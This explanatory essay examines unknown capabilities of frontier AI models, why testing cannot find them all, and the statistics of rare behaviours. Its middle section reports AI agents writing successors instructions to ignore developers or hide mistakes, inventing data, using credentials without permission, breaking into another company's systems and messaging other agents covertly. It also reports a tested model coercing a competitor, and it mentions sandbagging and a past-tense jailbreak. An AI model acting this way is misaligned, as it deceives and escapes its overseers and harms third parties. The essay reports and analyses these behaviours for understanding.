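# Unknown capabilities of frontier AI models and how they are discovered, from open-ended image-and-text prompting to systematic testing

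## What it means for a model's capability to be unknown

An unknown capability of an AI model is something the model can do that its developer has not observed, or has observed without recognising it. The term is mostly used about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, was a frontier model then but is not one now. Nobody, including the developers, has a full list of what a frontier model can do, because developers don't decide beforehand what each part of the model is for, the way engineers do when they design a dishwasher.

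### How a model comes by skills nobody listed

Conventional software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. Today's models instead use deep learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes. Developers build a network of simple processing units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called its weight. A training procedure repeatedly changes the weights so that the network does better on a very large set of examples.

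For a language model the examples are text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One greeting of 17 English words comes to 24 tokens in OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024). The network then receives a stretch of tokens and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for what comes next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next in the text, and shifts the weights slightly so that this token would have received a higher probability. Over the whole of the text, the procedure lowers the average of

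−log p(next token | tokens so far),

a quantity close to zero where the model gave the true token a probability close to one, and large where it gave it a small one. Developers run this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They call the stage pre-training.

This stage of training optimizes only that average, which has no separate term for arithmetic or French. But a network that can add will better predict what follows "23 + 34 =", and a network that can translate will do better on a page where an English paragraph repeats a French one. Training therefore tends to keep changes to the weights that produce such skills. Developers don't specify the skills individually or record each one as it appears. Nor can anyone reliably identify them by inspecting the finished network. Bengio and colleagues point out that it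 has billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, with information spread across many units at once, and that the techniques for explaining its inner workings can mislead.

After pre-training, developers tune the model, a stage also called post-training. They train it further on sample answers and reward it for outputs that people prefer and for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. At this stage they do aim at particular skills, so they have a partial list of the model's capabilities. The list leaves out any others that pre-training produced or that arose as side effects of tuning.

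### Images and text in one sequence

A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, audio or video. In a common design, software cuts an image into a grid of small squares, and a trained part of the network turns each square into a list of numbers. Text tokens go through a similar step. The squares and tokens then have the same format, and the network processes them as one sequence, in which any element can affect how it handles the others.

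A user can give a model instructions through text, an image, or both. They can type "translate this sign" under a photograph of a street, write the request on a piece of paper that appears in the photograph, or draw an arrow on the picture and type only "what does this one mean?". Engineers don't have to build a separate feature for each of these, and how well the model handles each one depends on what its training happened to produce.

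Training one network on several kinds of data also changes which capabilities there are to discover. ChatGPT's earlier voice mode chained three models: one turned speech into text, one answered the text, and one turned the answer back into speech. The transcript left out tone of voice, background noise and the number of people speaking, so the second model never received that information. OpenAI removed this limit by training GPT-4o as a single network for text, vision and audio, and said it was "just scratching the surface" of what the model could do.

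### Capability and behaviour

A capability is something a model can be made to do through prompts (the inputs users give it), tools or further training. Behaviour is what the model does on a given input, whether or not anyone asked for it. If a model refuses to explain how to pick a lock, the refusal is a behaviour, and it doesn't show whether the model could have explained it correctly.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate the difference between having a skill and performing well with the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Kevin will get vases wrong in a badly lit room or when he is distracted, but he still has the skill. A language model's results also depend on conditions that have little to do with the skill being tested. Harding and Sharadin cite cases in which a model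 with the same weights produced different results because of the wording of the prompt, the presence of worked examples, the rule for picking an output from the probabilities, or the way the text was split into tokens. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) groups several such conditions under "operational context", together with the tools available and the number of tokens or queries that testers allow.

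Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual methods: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, keeping the best of several attempts, and having several copies of the model criticise one another's answers. Another method is to build a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

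The range of "reachable conditions" is open to dispute. Harding and Sharadin suggest that a sufficiently complex scaffold makes a new model. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a mathematical treatment of what evaluators can certify, counts a fine-tuned model as a different agent if one identifies the agent with its weights. On that narrow view, a skill that appears only after further training was never a capability of the original model. A wider view, which counts skills that appear with scaffolding or further training, is more useful to anyone concerned with what people will do with a model, because users build their own scaffolds and can train the model further if the developer has released the weights. The wider view needs a limit, because engineers could teach almost any network almost anything with enough new data, and "capability" would then mean very little. The definition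 therefore includes skills that light tuning brings out and excludes those that long training creates, though there is no sharp border between the two.

### Four senses of "unknown"

In the simplest case, a capability is unknown because nobody has tested for it. Bengio and colleagues explain that people use AI models for so many purposes that testers cannot anticipate them all before release. Even trivial changes to a prompt can matter. They cite researchers who found that putting a harmful request into the past tense could be enough to get it past a model's safety training. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) add that testers look only for abilities they can imagine. They suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might spot biological threats that would not occur to any human.

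A capability can remain unknown because people tested for it badly. Barnett and Thiergart describe one such case. CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), tested whether models could exploit weaknesses in software. One class of weakness was the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 5% of these cases. A project called Naptime then put the same model into a new scaffold (the software that prompts a model and gives it tools). The model succeeded in 71% of cases at the first attempt, and in all of them with several attempts. Someone who had seen only the first result would have concluded that the model was nearly useless for the task.

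People can also observe a capability without recognising that it is important. For example, parents who hear a small child read the back of a cereal packet aloud might assume that she is reciting the advertisement. Mahran formalises this point. An evaluator's verdict depends only on the distinctions the evaluator can draw, so two answers that look alike to the evaluator get the same mark, even if one contains much more than the other. Benchmarks are prone to this problem because their designers decide in advance what counts as success. Harding and Sharadin argue that some capabilities will probably never suit benchmarks, including abilities that most people lack and therefore understand poorly, such as making new discoveries in mathematics.

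Finally, a company may know about a capability and not publish it. Bengio and colleagues report that developers keep much of what they learn from internal tests to themselves, and that the leading companies have in-house systems more capable than anything the public can use. By the strict definition, such a capability is not unknown, since the developer has observed it. But customers, regulators and outside researchers still don't know about it, and they need the developer to disclose it, not to test more. Users may also have relied on some trick for months before anyone at the company hears of it.

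### Why one success outweighs many failures

A model can do a task if it does so reliably under at least one reachable set of conditions, so finding one such set proves the capability. Proving that a model cannot do a task requires showing that it fails under every reachable set of conditions. A tester would have to rule out every prompt, scaffold and tuning method, including those not yet invented. According to Barnett and Thiergart, tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out the best the model can do. In October 2026, Mahran called this a commonplace of the field. How much confidence a given number of failed tests should give is a separate, statistical question.

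A correct answer does not always show that a model has a capability. Harding and Sharadin describe a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. Given enough time, it will answer any question correctly, yet it has almost no real capabilities. In another of their examples, a user tells a model to reply "57" to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The reply is correct but is no evidence that the model can add. A model may also answer correctly because it memorized the question and answer from its training data. To demonstrate a capability, the model must succeed repeatedly in some setting, on new examples, by actually doing the task. A single striking screenshot does not meet that standard, but it is a good reason to test further.

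Repeated failures under good conditions can be evidence that an ability is missing. If Kevin misjudges vase after vase in good light, with all the time he wants, it becomes reasonable to doubt his ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept a version of this argument for deliberate misuse, where only what people can get the model to do matters. If testers are better at elicitation than any likely attacker and still find nothing, their failure is informative. But they doubt that current testing comes close to this standard, and think it "extremely likely" that it overlooks important dangers or draws out too little of what models can do. The argument also assumes that the model is not sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability on the test. Mahran proves that, in an idealised setting where the same input always gets the same reply, a tester who sees only behaviour cannot expose a model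 that perfectly imitates a weaker one.

This difference between presence and absence determines how much each kind of evidence can contribute. Developers' own statements come first because developers know their models best, although they cannot identify the capabilities they don't know about. The theory of testing then explains why more testing alone would not reveal everything, and prediction studies show how far researchers can foresee a capability before it appears. The discoveries come next, since they can prove presence: experts try combinations of images and text, users find things after release, and automated searches run far more inputs than people could. Controlled experiments on elicitation address the harder question of how much a failed test has missed. Pre-release checks come last because developers must decide whether to release a model when much of their evidence consists of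 things it failed to do.

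## What developers say they do not know

In March 2023, Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue as to the true extent of GPT-4's capability surface". On 13 May 2024, OpenAI wrote that it was "just scratching the surface" of what GPT-4o could do, because this was its first model to combine text, vision and audio. When GPT-4.5 came out, OpenAI said it was "still exploring what it's capable of" and was keen to see people use the model in ways the company might not have expected.

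OpenAI knew more about GPT-4o than it showed in its launch presentation, which dealt mainly with speech. It published experiments with pictures on the announcement page. In one, someone asked for a robot's view of its own hands typing a diary, then for the same sheet with a second entry, then for the robot tearing the sheet in two with the text still legible. The Decoder's *GPT-4o has a few tricks up its sleeve* describes the others, including a cartoon character recognisable from scene to scene, newly designed fonts, and 3D renderings of objects from several angles. One task was to draw three stacked cubes with the right letters and colours in the right order, which had long been difficult for image generators. By The Decoder's count, six of the seven pictures were fully correct. Users couldn't check any of this at the time, because OpenAI first released the model with text as its only output.

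OpenAI had seen these picture skills and put examples on its website, so they were not unknown capabilities. They mostly show that a company's stage presentation is a poor guide to what it knows. The remark about scratching the surface referred to any capabilities beyond these. It is weak evidence because it was almost bound to be true, given how such models acquire their skills, and OpenAI risked nothing by writing it on a page that promoted the product.

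### A voice nobody had asked for

OpenAI made a more informative admission three months later in its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024). A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, limits and risks at release. OpenAI had recruited more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a system misbehave, and their instructions included "exploratory capability discovery", which meant trying things to see what the model would do. They spoke 45 languages between them and worked from early March to late June 2024. Ten of them began with an early version that took in only sound and text, one exchange at a time. Later groups of 30 and then 65 held longer conversations and could use images, and in the last phase 65 people talked to the model in real time through the phone app.

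During this testing OpenAI observed "rare instances" in which the model, without being asked, spoke in a voice like the user's. It gave no figure for how often this happened. In a recording it published from a session with a red teamer, the model bursts out with "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice similar to the red teamer's. A likely explanation is that such models predict what comes next in a stretch of sound, and after the user has spoken, one plausible continuation is more speech in the user's voice.

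OpenAI had known for some time that a model could copy a voice from a short clip. An earlier OpenAI system, Voice Engine, raised very similar risks, and the company listed impersonation among the dangers of GPT-4o. It did not expect the model to copy voices when nobody wanted it to. OpenAI's standard tests would probably have missed this behaviour. For most of them, the company turned written questions into speech, played them to the model and scored only the text of the reply. The transcript is the same whichever voice the model uses, so someone had to listen to the audio to notice the wrong one. OpenAI named this as a limitation of the method.

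OpenAI responded by training the model further on examples that used only preset voices, which it had created with actors. It also built a classifier, a separate program that checks the voice while the model is speaking and ends the conversation if the voice doesn't match the chosen one. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about one alarm in 25 was false in English and one in 20 in other languages. The classifier does not remove the model's underlying ability to imitate voices, and OpenAI wrote that unintentional voice generation "still exists as a weakness of the model".

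The only evidence for this is OpenAI's own account and one recording, but the account is specific and unflattering to the product, and listeners can judge the recording for themselves. OpenAI gave this account only after announcing in May that it would limit the model to preset voices, an announcement that did not mention any imitation. Red teamers had been testing the model since March, so the limit may have been a response to what they heard, or only a precaution against fraud.

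### Unexpected behaviour in 2026

By 2026 developers' admissions had become broader and more worried. OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. That week its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that models were becoming "superhuman" in some respects and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*. *AI creators race to understand their creations* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that he had written two days before the release that "no one fully understands the consequences" of such capable AI. Altman named no specific capability in either remark, and "consequences" could equally mean effects on jobs or politics. He also made both remarks in the week of the launch, when OpenAI was billing Astra as the world's most intelligent model and its president was calling it a "generational leap in capability".

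*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a model that OpenAI had trained to work on long tasks and given to a limited number of its own staff. In use, the model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI withdrew access and used the failures to design new tests. In another research post, OpenAI says more generally that some "unknown unknowns" appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

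Two months later, on 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit group, published a report on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They found roughly 17,000 posts there by OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI officials had known about the episode and decided against publishing it, according to Reuters reporting cited in Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The company said it had not disclosed the episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it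 had already reported.

OpenAI published the rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. Misalignment here means a model acts against what its developers or users intend. Some models wrote summaries for later runs of themselves that included instructions to ignore the developer or hide mistakes. Some invented data and presented it as genuine. One used another party's access credential without permission. Others put files on the public internet without asking the user, or exchanged messages and files with other agents through channels not meant for that.

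OpenAI called the six safety incidents an initial set of disclosures, with more to come. According to Global News, the company said they did not reflect the full range or severity of what the new rules cover. OpenAI also warned against using them to judge how often such behaviour occurs, though it did give rates for one behaviour. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a model told its successor to conceal something in 2.15% of the summaries OpenAI monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.27% for Astra.

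Few of these reports concern strictly unknown capabilities. Everyone knew that an agent with internet access can upload a file, but OpenAI had not expected an agent to do so in order to have a source to cite. The messages between agents are a partial exception. According to Mediafax, OpenAI thinks such contact can increase the computing resources effectively available to an agent and undermine the assumption that test runs are independent. If an agent can read other agents' notes during a test, its score may partly reflect their work, which would mislead the developer about what one agent can do alone.

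### Skills that arrived without a plan

Anthropic (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The model was so good at finding weaknesses in software that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so they could repair their own code first. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks, and the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously.

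It is easy to read too much into that statement. Anthropic could have expected some improvement without aiming for it, because a program's weaknesses are mistakes in its code, and a model that learns to write and correct code learns much of what it takes to find them. Anthropic also knew about the skill before outsiders got the model, since it had tested for it and restricted access because of the results. Mythos is good evidence that a model can gain a major capability its developer did not train for, but much weaker evidence that the developer will fail to notice it.

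Before letting staff use Mythos as an agent, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment tests and ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. The tests missed the most concerning behaviours, according to hugobowne's summary of the system card, *Alignment Assessment (Part 1)*. Anthropic also reported that in one internal test the model, acting as a business operator, made a competitor dependent on it for supplies and then threatened to withhold those supplies to control prices, as retold in Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026).

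In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and admitted that his company might be running the wrong tests. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives internal measurements of how well OpenAI's models predict text after pre-training. The measure is log-perplexity, the average loss that pre-training lowers, calculated on text kept out of the training data. Perplexity is e raised to that average, assuming the natural logarithm, as is usual in the field. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

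The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the essay's main figures. The two middle columns below are conversions of those figures.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the true token | Ability that OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning in words |
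| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | new results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | about 50% | not known |

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" in the range in the last row. He wrote that he doesn't know what they will be and that "we may not be testing for them today". In his example from mathematics, OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year, so people at the company noticed immediately when a model began to solve them, with one answer after another appearing in a single chat thread. They would have had no such warning of a skill they weren't testing for.

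There are reasons to be cautious about the figures, though they don't weaken the admission about missing tests. OpenAI took the test material from its own internal code, and it admits that the sample is small. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same despite being nearly three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. He also doubts that the lower score caused the jump in mathematics, since so much else was improving over the same period. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape results from how OpenAI measured it.

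Two days after Pachocki's essay, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on models that outsiders cannot examine. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies told her that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI are far more powerful than the public ones. They said that recent advances had shocked researchers and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release such models safely. The number of sources makes it unlikely that one aggrieved employee invented the story. But the sources are anonymous, some work elsewhere, and "shocked" describes people's reactions without specifying what a model did. Neither company disputed the central claim in the replies Mills reports. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's said that "keeping a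 model internal doesn't make it safe".

### How far to believe them

Courts give extra weight to statements that harm the speaker, because people seldom invent things to their own disadvantage. Several of these admissions meet that standard. A company gains little by telling customers that its model invented figures and planned to hide the fact. Pachocki acknowledged that his measurements would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

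These drawbacks are hard to check, though, and OpenAI itself is describing them. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, drew the opposite conclusion about the measurements, reasoning that they can't be very sensitive if OpenAI was willing to publish them. The six reports are also less impressive because they appeared twelve days after outside researchers had exposed the wiki episode, and Global News notes that OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties reported them. At least one of the six was already partly public. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, employees had already described at a conference how agents used an internal system as a message board.

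Sceptics can also argue that developers help sell a model by saying its capabilities are unknown. "We don't know what it can do" makes a product sound impressive, and "too powerful to release" does so even more. OpenAI kept its July report off its official account because it worried that people would take the report for self-promotional hype, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. A company bent on publicity would have used its largest channel, but the worry itself suggests that OpenAI thinks frightening news can work as advertising. The sceptics' argument explains Altman's launch-week remarks and the line about scratching the surface quite well, but not the voice recording, and still less the reports of hidden mistakes, which give customers reason to trust the product less.

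Admitting ignorance might also protect a company legally. If users later discover a harmful ability, the developer can say that it warned everyone and concealed nothing. But a plaintiff could ask why it released something it did not understand. Companies can also have legal reasons to stay silent. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic, which had recently sold shares to the public, could not easily match OpenAI's publication before a quiet period ended on 14 December. Investors might ask why the figures were missing from its prospectus and challenge every choice behind them. He also notes that Anthropic says in the prospectus that its chief executive's call to slow down the industry "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". When a company's public essays and filings differ like this, the filings are the better guide to what it will stand behind, because it can be sued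 over them.

Companies have confirmed that they know more than they publish. OpenAI knew about the wiki and decided not to disclose it. It described its past reporting on misalignment as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models*). In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that in mid-2023 he and a colleague saw the first results that convinced them they could scale up reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI first released such a model to the public in September 2024. For about a year, outsiders were guessing about something that people inside the company had good reason to expect.

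The dates in the September reports show roughly how long OpenAI was unaware of an event and how long it then knew before publishing. Mediafax gives the dates of the event and its discovery for two of the cases. In one, a model wrote improper instructions to its successors on 18 July. OpenAI noticed 22 days later, on 9 August, and published after another 38 days. In the other, a credential was used without authorisation on 15 May. OpenAI found this ten days later and reported it after another 114. Both times, OpenAI took longer to publish after the discovery than it had taken to discover the event, but some of that time will have gone into investigation, and two cases are very few.

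A similar comparison for capabilities would need a record from before release. Anthropic has already used a suitable technique. Some people thought the company had exaggerated Mythos's skill at finding software flaws, and a reader commenting on Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos The System Card* replied that Anthropic had published hashes of the flaws it would reveal later. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a document. It doesn't reveal the contents, but even a small change to the document produces a different string. Once Anthropic publishes a description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had that text in April. This proves only that the description existed by then, not how much help the model had in finding the flaw.

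A developer could do the same with a list of every notable ability its staff had seen in a new model, including those it preferred not to announce. A year later, outsiders could compare the list with what users had found. Abilities missing from the list would have been unknown to the company, or at least unrecognised, while any on the list but not in the system card would have been kept secret. If a year of heavy use turned up almost nothing new, the talk of unknown capabilities would look like salesmanship. Because a company could leave things off its list, somebody independent would also need access to its internal records. Even that access has limits. In a July incident, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. VandeHei and Allen report that the outside investigators had so much material to read that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable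 AI agents".

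## Why testing cannot cover everything a model might do

A developer can list only the model abilities its staff have come across. To complete the list, they would have to test everything the model might do, and simple arithmetic shows how many tests that would take.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose a model has 100 elementary skills, including reading handwriting, translating French, converting units and multiplying. Many useful tasks need several skills at once. A user who photographs a handwritten French recipe and asks for the quantities in ounces, for eight people instead of four, needs all the skills just named. The number of ways to choose four skills out of 100 is

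(100 × 99 × 98 × 97) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 3,921,225.

The user can also present each skill's part of the task as text, as an image or as both. Three options for each of four skills multiply the count by 3⁴ = 81, to 317,619,225 tasks.

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had an AI model invent tasks and test a model on them, at about ten US cents per task. At that price, one test of each text-only combination would cost about $392,000, and one test of each of the 318 million about $32 million. A large AI company could afford that. It could not afford much more ambitious versions of the same exercise:

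| Skills on the list | Skills per task | Tasks in text only | Tasks in text, image or both | Cost of one test each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 3.9 million | 318 million | $32 million |
| 100 | 5 | 75 million | 18.3 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 1,000 | 4 | 41 billion | 3.35 trillion | $335 billion |

These prices cover one attempt at one wording of each task. A careful tester might want ten wordings and ten attempts at each, which would raise the price in even the cheapest row to $3.2 billion. Tasks that take an agent hours would also cost far more than ten cents.

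### Whether skills combine predictably

Testing a calculator on every pair of numbers is unnecessary, because anyone who knows that it adds correctly can predict its answers. If a model could do a combined task whenever it had each of the skills involved, it would be enough to test 100 skills in three forms each, using 300 tests at a total cost of $30. If some pairs of skills helped or hindered each other, but larger groups had no additional effects, testing every pair in every form would take 44,550 tests and cost about $4,500.

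There is some evidence for this kind of regularity. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science each one demands. They trained a program to predict from these ratings which questions each of 15 language models would get right. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 81% for types of task that were not in its training data and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. The drop on new benchmarks came mostly from reasoning models, the kind developers now rely on.

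Direct tests of combined skills give worse results. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measures the "compositionality gap", the share of cases in which a model gets each of two steps right separately but fails when it must do both. Press and colleagues found this gap in GPT-3 models in 2022, and the 2025 paper confirms it in newer models. *AgentCoMa* (2025) combines a commonsense step with an arithmetic step. Models could usually solve both steps separately but solved only 51% of the combined tasks, and the gap was as large for reasoning models as for others. People without special training did about as well on the combined tasks as on the separate steps.

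In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) split 354 mathematics problems into steps and gave them to six models. On 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model solved every step they tested but failed the whole problem in all eight attempts, even when given a list of the steps and their answers. The range fell to 24–37% after they removed apparent grading errors. These shares are high partly because Wang and colleagues had selected problems that one model could solve in pieces but not as a whole. They did not test the last step separately, because its answer is the answer to the problem, so some of these failures may come from a missing skill in that step.

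*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports the most extreme result, from small models whose weights stayed fixed. Researchers taught each skill by training a block of 20 numerical vectors, which they placed in front of the input like an added instruction. One skill moved the first digit of a number to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swapped neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328. With both blocks in front of the input, the models averaged at most 6.4% accuracy on such combined digit tasks and at most 7.6% in a similar experiment on editing records. When the researchers ran the model twice, using the first result as input for the second step, average accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%.

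In the same experiment, the new digit skills usually combined well with operations that the model had practised alongside them, with a median accuracy of 100%. But the researchers also trained skills next to particular partner blocks, and when they replaced each partner with another block that performed the same operation, median accuracy fell from 98.0% to 12.7% on one model and from 95.3% to 0.5% on another. These are artificial skills in small models, and skills that a frontier model acquires in pre-training may combine much more easily. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model which can do A and B separately can do them together.

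In all these experiments, someone who judged the model by its separate skills would have expected too much of it. But the two-run result shows that testers can also underestimate a model, which matters to a developer worried about hidden abilities. A tester who tried each pair once, in a single run, would have recorded nearly all of them as impossible, when almost all were possible with two runs. Those successes still count as capabilities, because anyone can call a model twice. So even if someone paid for all 318 million single tests, the results would not establish what the model can do.

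The factor of 81 for images is easier to reduce. *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities* (Ontalvilla, Ormazabal and Azkune, 2025) compared models' scores on the same questions given as plain text and as pictures of the text. LLaVA 1.6-Vicuna-13B, an older open model, averaged 47.9% on the text and 18.9% on the pictures. The larger and newer Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 91.5% and 89.5%, so testing it in both forms would mostly have repeated the same test. This may not hold for images in general. When Qwen had to count objects in photographs, it scored 65.2% when asked directly and 70.4% when it first marked the objects and then counted the marks.

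A tester who can neither run nor predict every combination can take a random sample. In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) drew random sets of language skills and asked models to use each set in a few sentences on a random topic. For example, a model might have to use a metaphor, a red herring and a logical deduction in a text about sewing. They found that a few hundred draws gave a reliable average. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills at once, and they estimated that at least a third of its correct answers used a mixture of skills and topic that had never appeared in its training text. But an average doesn't show which combinations a model can handle. If a model succeeded at 2% of the 318 million tasks, it would have more than six million abilities, and a sample of 400 tasks would reveal about eight of them.

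### What a clean series of tests proves

Sampling is also the usual way to look for rare behaviours. Suppose a behaviour occurs in a share p of uses, and testers run n independent tests without seeing it. The chance of such a clean series is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the behaviour were more common than 3/n, fewer than one in 20 series of n tests would fail to show it.

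If a behaviour doesn't appear in 10,000 tests, the upper bound on its rate is 0.03%, so it could still occur up to 30,000 times in 100 million uses. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't establish that. Lowering the bound to one occurrence in 100 million uses would take 300 million tests without the behaviour, which would cost $30 million at ten cents each. Researchers have also tried to forecast rare behaviours from small samples, but these forecasts need further assumptions.

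Drug companies face the same problem with side effects that no patient had during a trial. They use the rule of three to set an upper limit on the risk, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of such trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. OpenAI's transcript-based tests of GPT-4o would not have been thorough enough, because they would have missed imitated voices however often OpenAI ran them.

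The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose 1% of real conversations take place in noisy rooms, the model misbehaves in 5% of those, and the test set contains only clean recordings. The model may pass all 10,000 tests, but in 100 million uses it will misbehave about 50,000 times, well above the calculated maximum of 30,000. More tests of the same kind would increase the error by lowering the calculated maximum without changing the true rate.

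Tests that resemble one another cause a similar error. Testers who reword each of 100 scenarios 100 times have 10,000 prompts, but if the scenario determines the result, they have only 100 independent tests, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. OpenAI's agents broke the assumption of independence more directly when they left messages for one another between runs.

Even a perfectly representative sample reflects only how people were using the model when the testers drew it. If someone finds a prompt that produces a forbidden answer and posts it online, thousands of people may copy it the next day. Attackers also don't choose prompts at random, and will keep using one that works. Testers can partly compensate by concentrating on the inputs they consider most dangerous. If those are the worst inputs, the bound will overstate the risk in ordinary use, but it won't cover dangerous inputs that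 nobody thought of.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

To use the rule of three, testers must know which behaviour they are looking for. The Good–Turing estimate instead gives the approximate chance that the next test will show a new kind of behaviour. To calculate it, testers sort the results of n tests into kinds, count the kinds that appeared exactly once, and divide that count by n.

The reasoning is short. Imagine running one more test, so that there are n + 1, and shuffling them. Each test is equally likely to come last. The last test shows something new only if its kind occurs once among all n + 1. The chance of a new kind after n tests is therefore the expected number of kinds seen once in n + 1 tests, divided by n + 1. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in language models, gives the identity in full. If kind y has probability p_y, both quantities equal

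Σ p_y (1 − p_y)ⁿ,

which adds up, over all kinds, the chance that the next test shows a kind and the previous n did not. In practice, testers have only n results, so they use the number of kinds seen once in those.

Suppose a company samples 10,000 conversations and its reviewers sort the model's behavior into 400 kinds, 60 of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next conversation shows a new kind is 60/10,000, or 0.6%. If the sample represents real use, about 600,000 of the next 100 million conversations will involve a kind of behavior the reviewers had not seen. By the rule of three, any particular unseen kind probably appears in less than 3/10,000, or 0.03%, of conversations, so the 0.6% must include at least 20 new kinds and could include thousands.

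In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied an extended version of the method to language models. They asked each model 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems and checked the answers against Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites. GPT-4o named 702 different theorems. They estimated, based on how often each theorem came up, that the total would reach 1,189 if they asked 100 times as many further questions. GPT-3.5 named more theorems, 868, but had a lower estimated total of 1,064.

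Their results also show how rough such estimates can be. For Qwen2.5-7B, the method predicted 95 more diseases of particular body parts but no more diseases overall, even though the overall count includes diseases of body parts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it estimated a total of 201 theorems, surely far fewer than the model could name. The model had probably kept naming the same famous theorems, and the method can only predict what repeating the same prompt would produce. A different prompt might produce hundreds of others.

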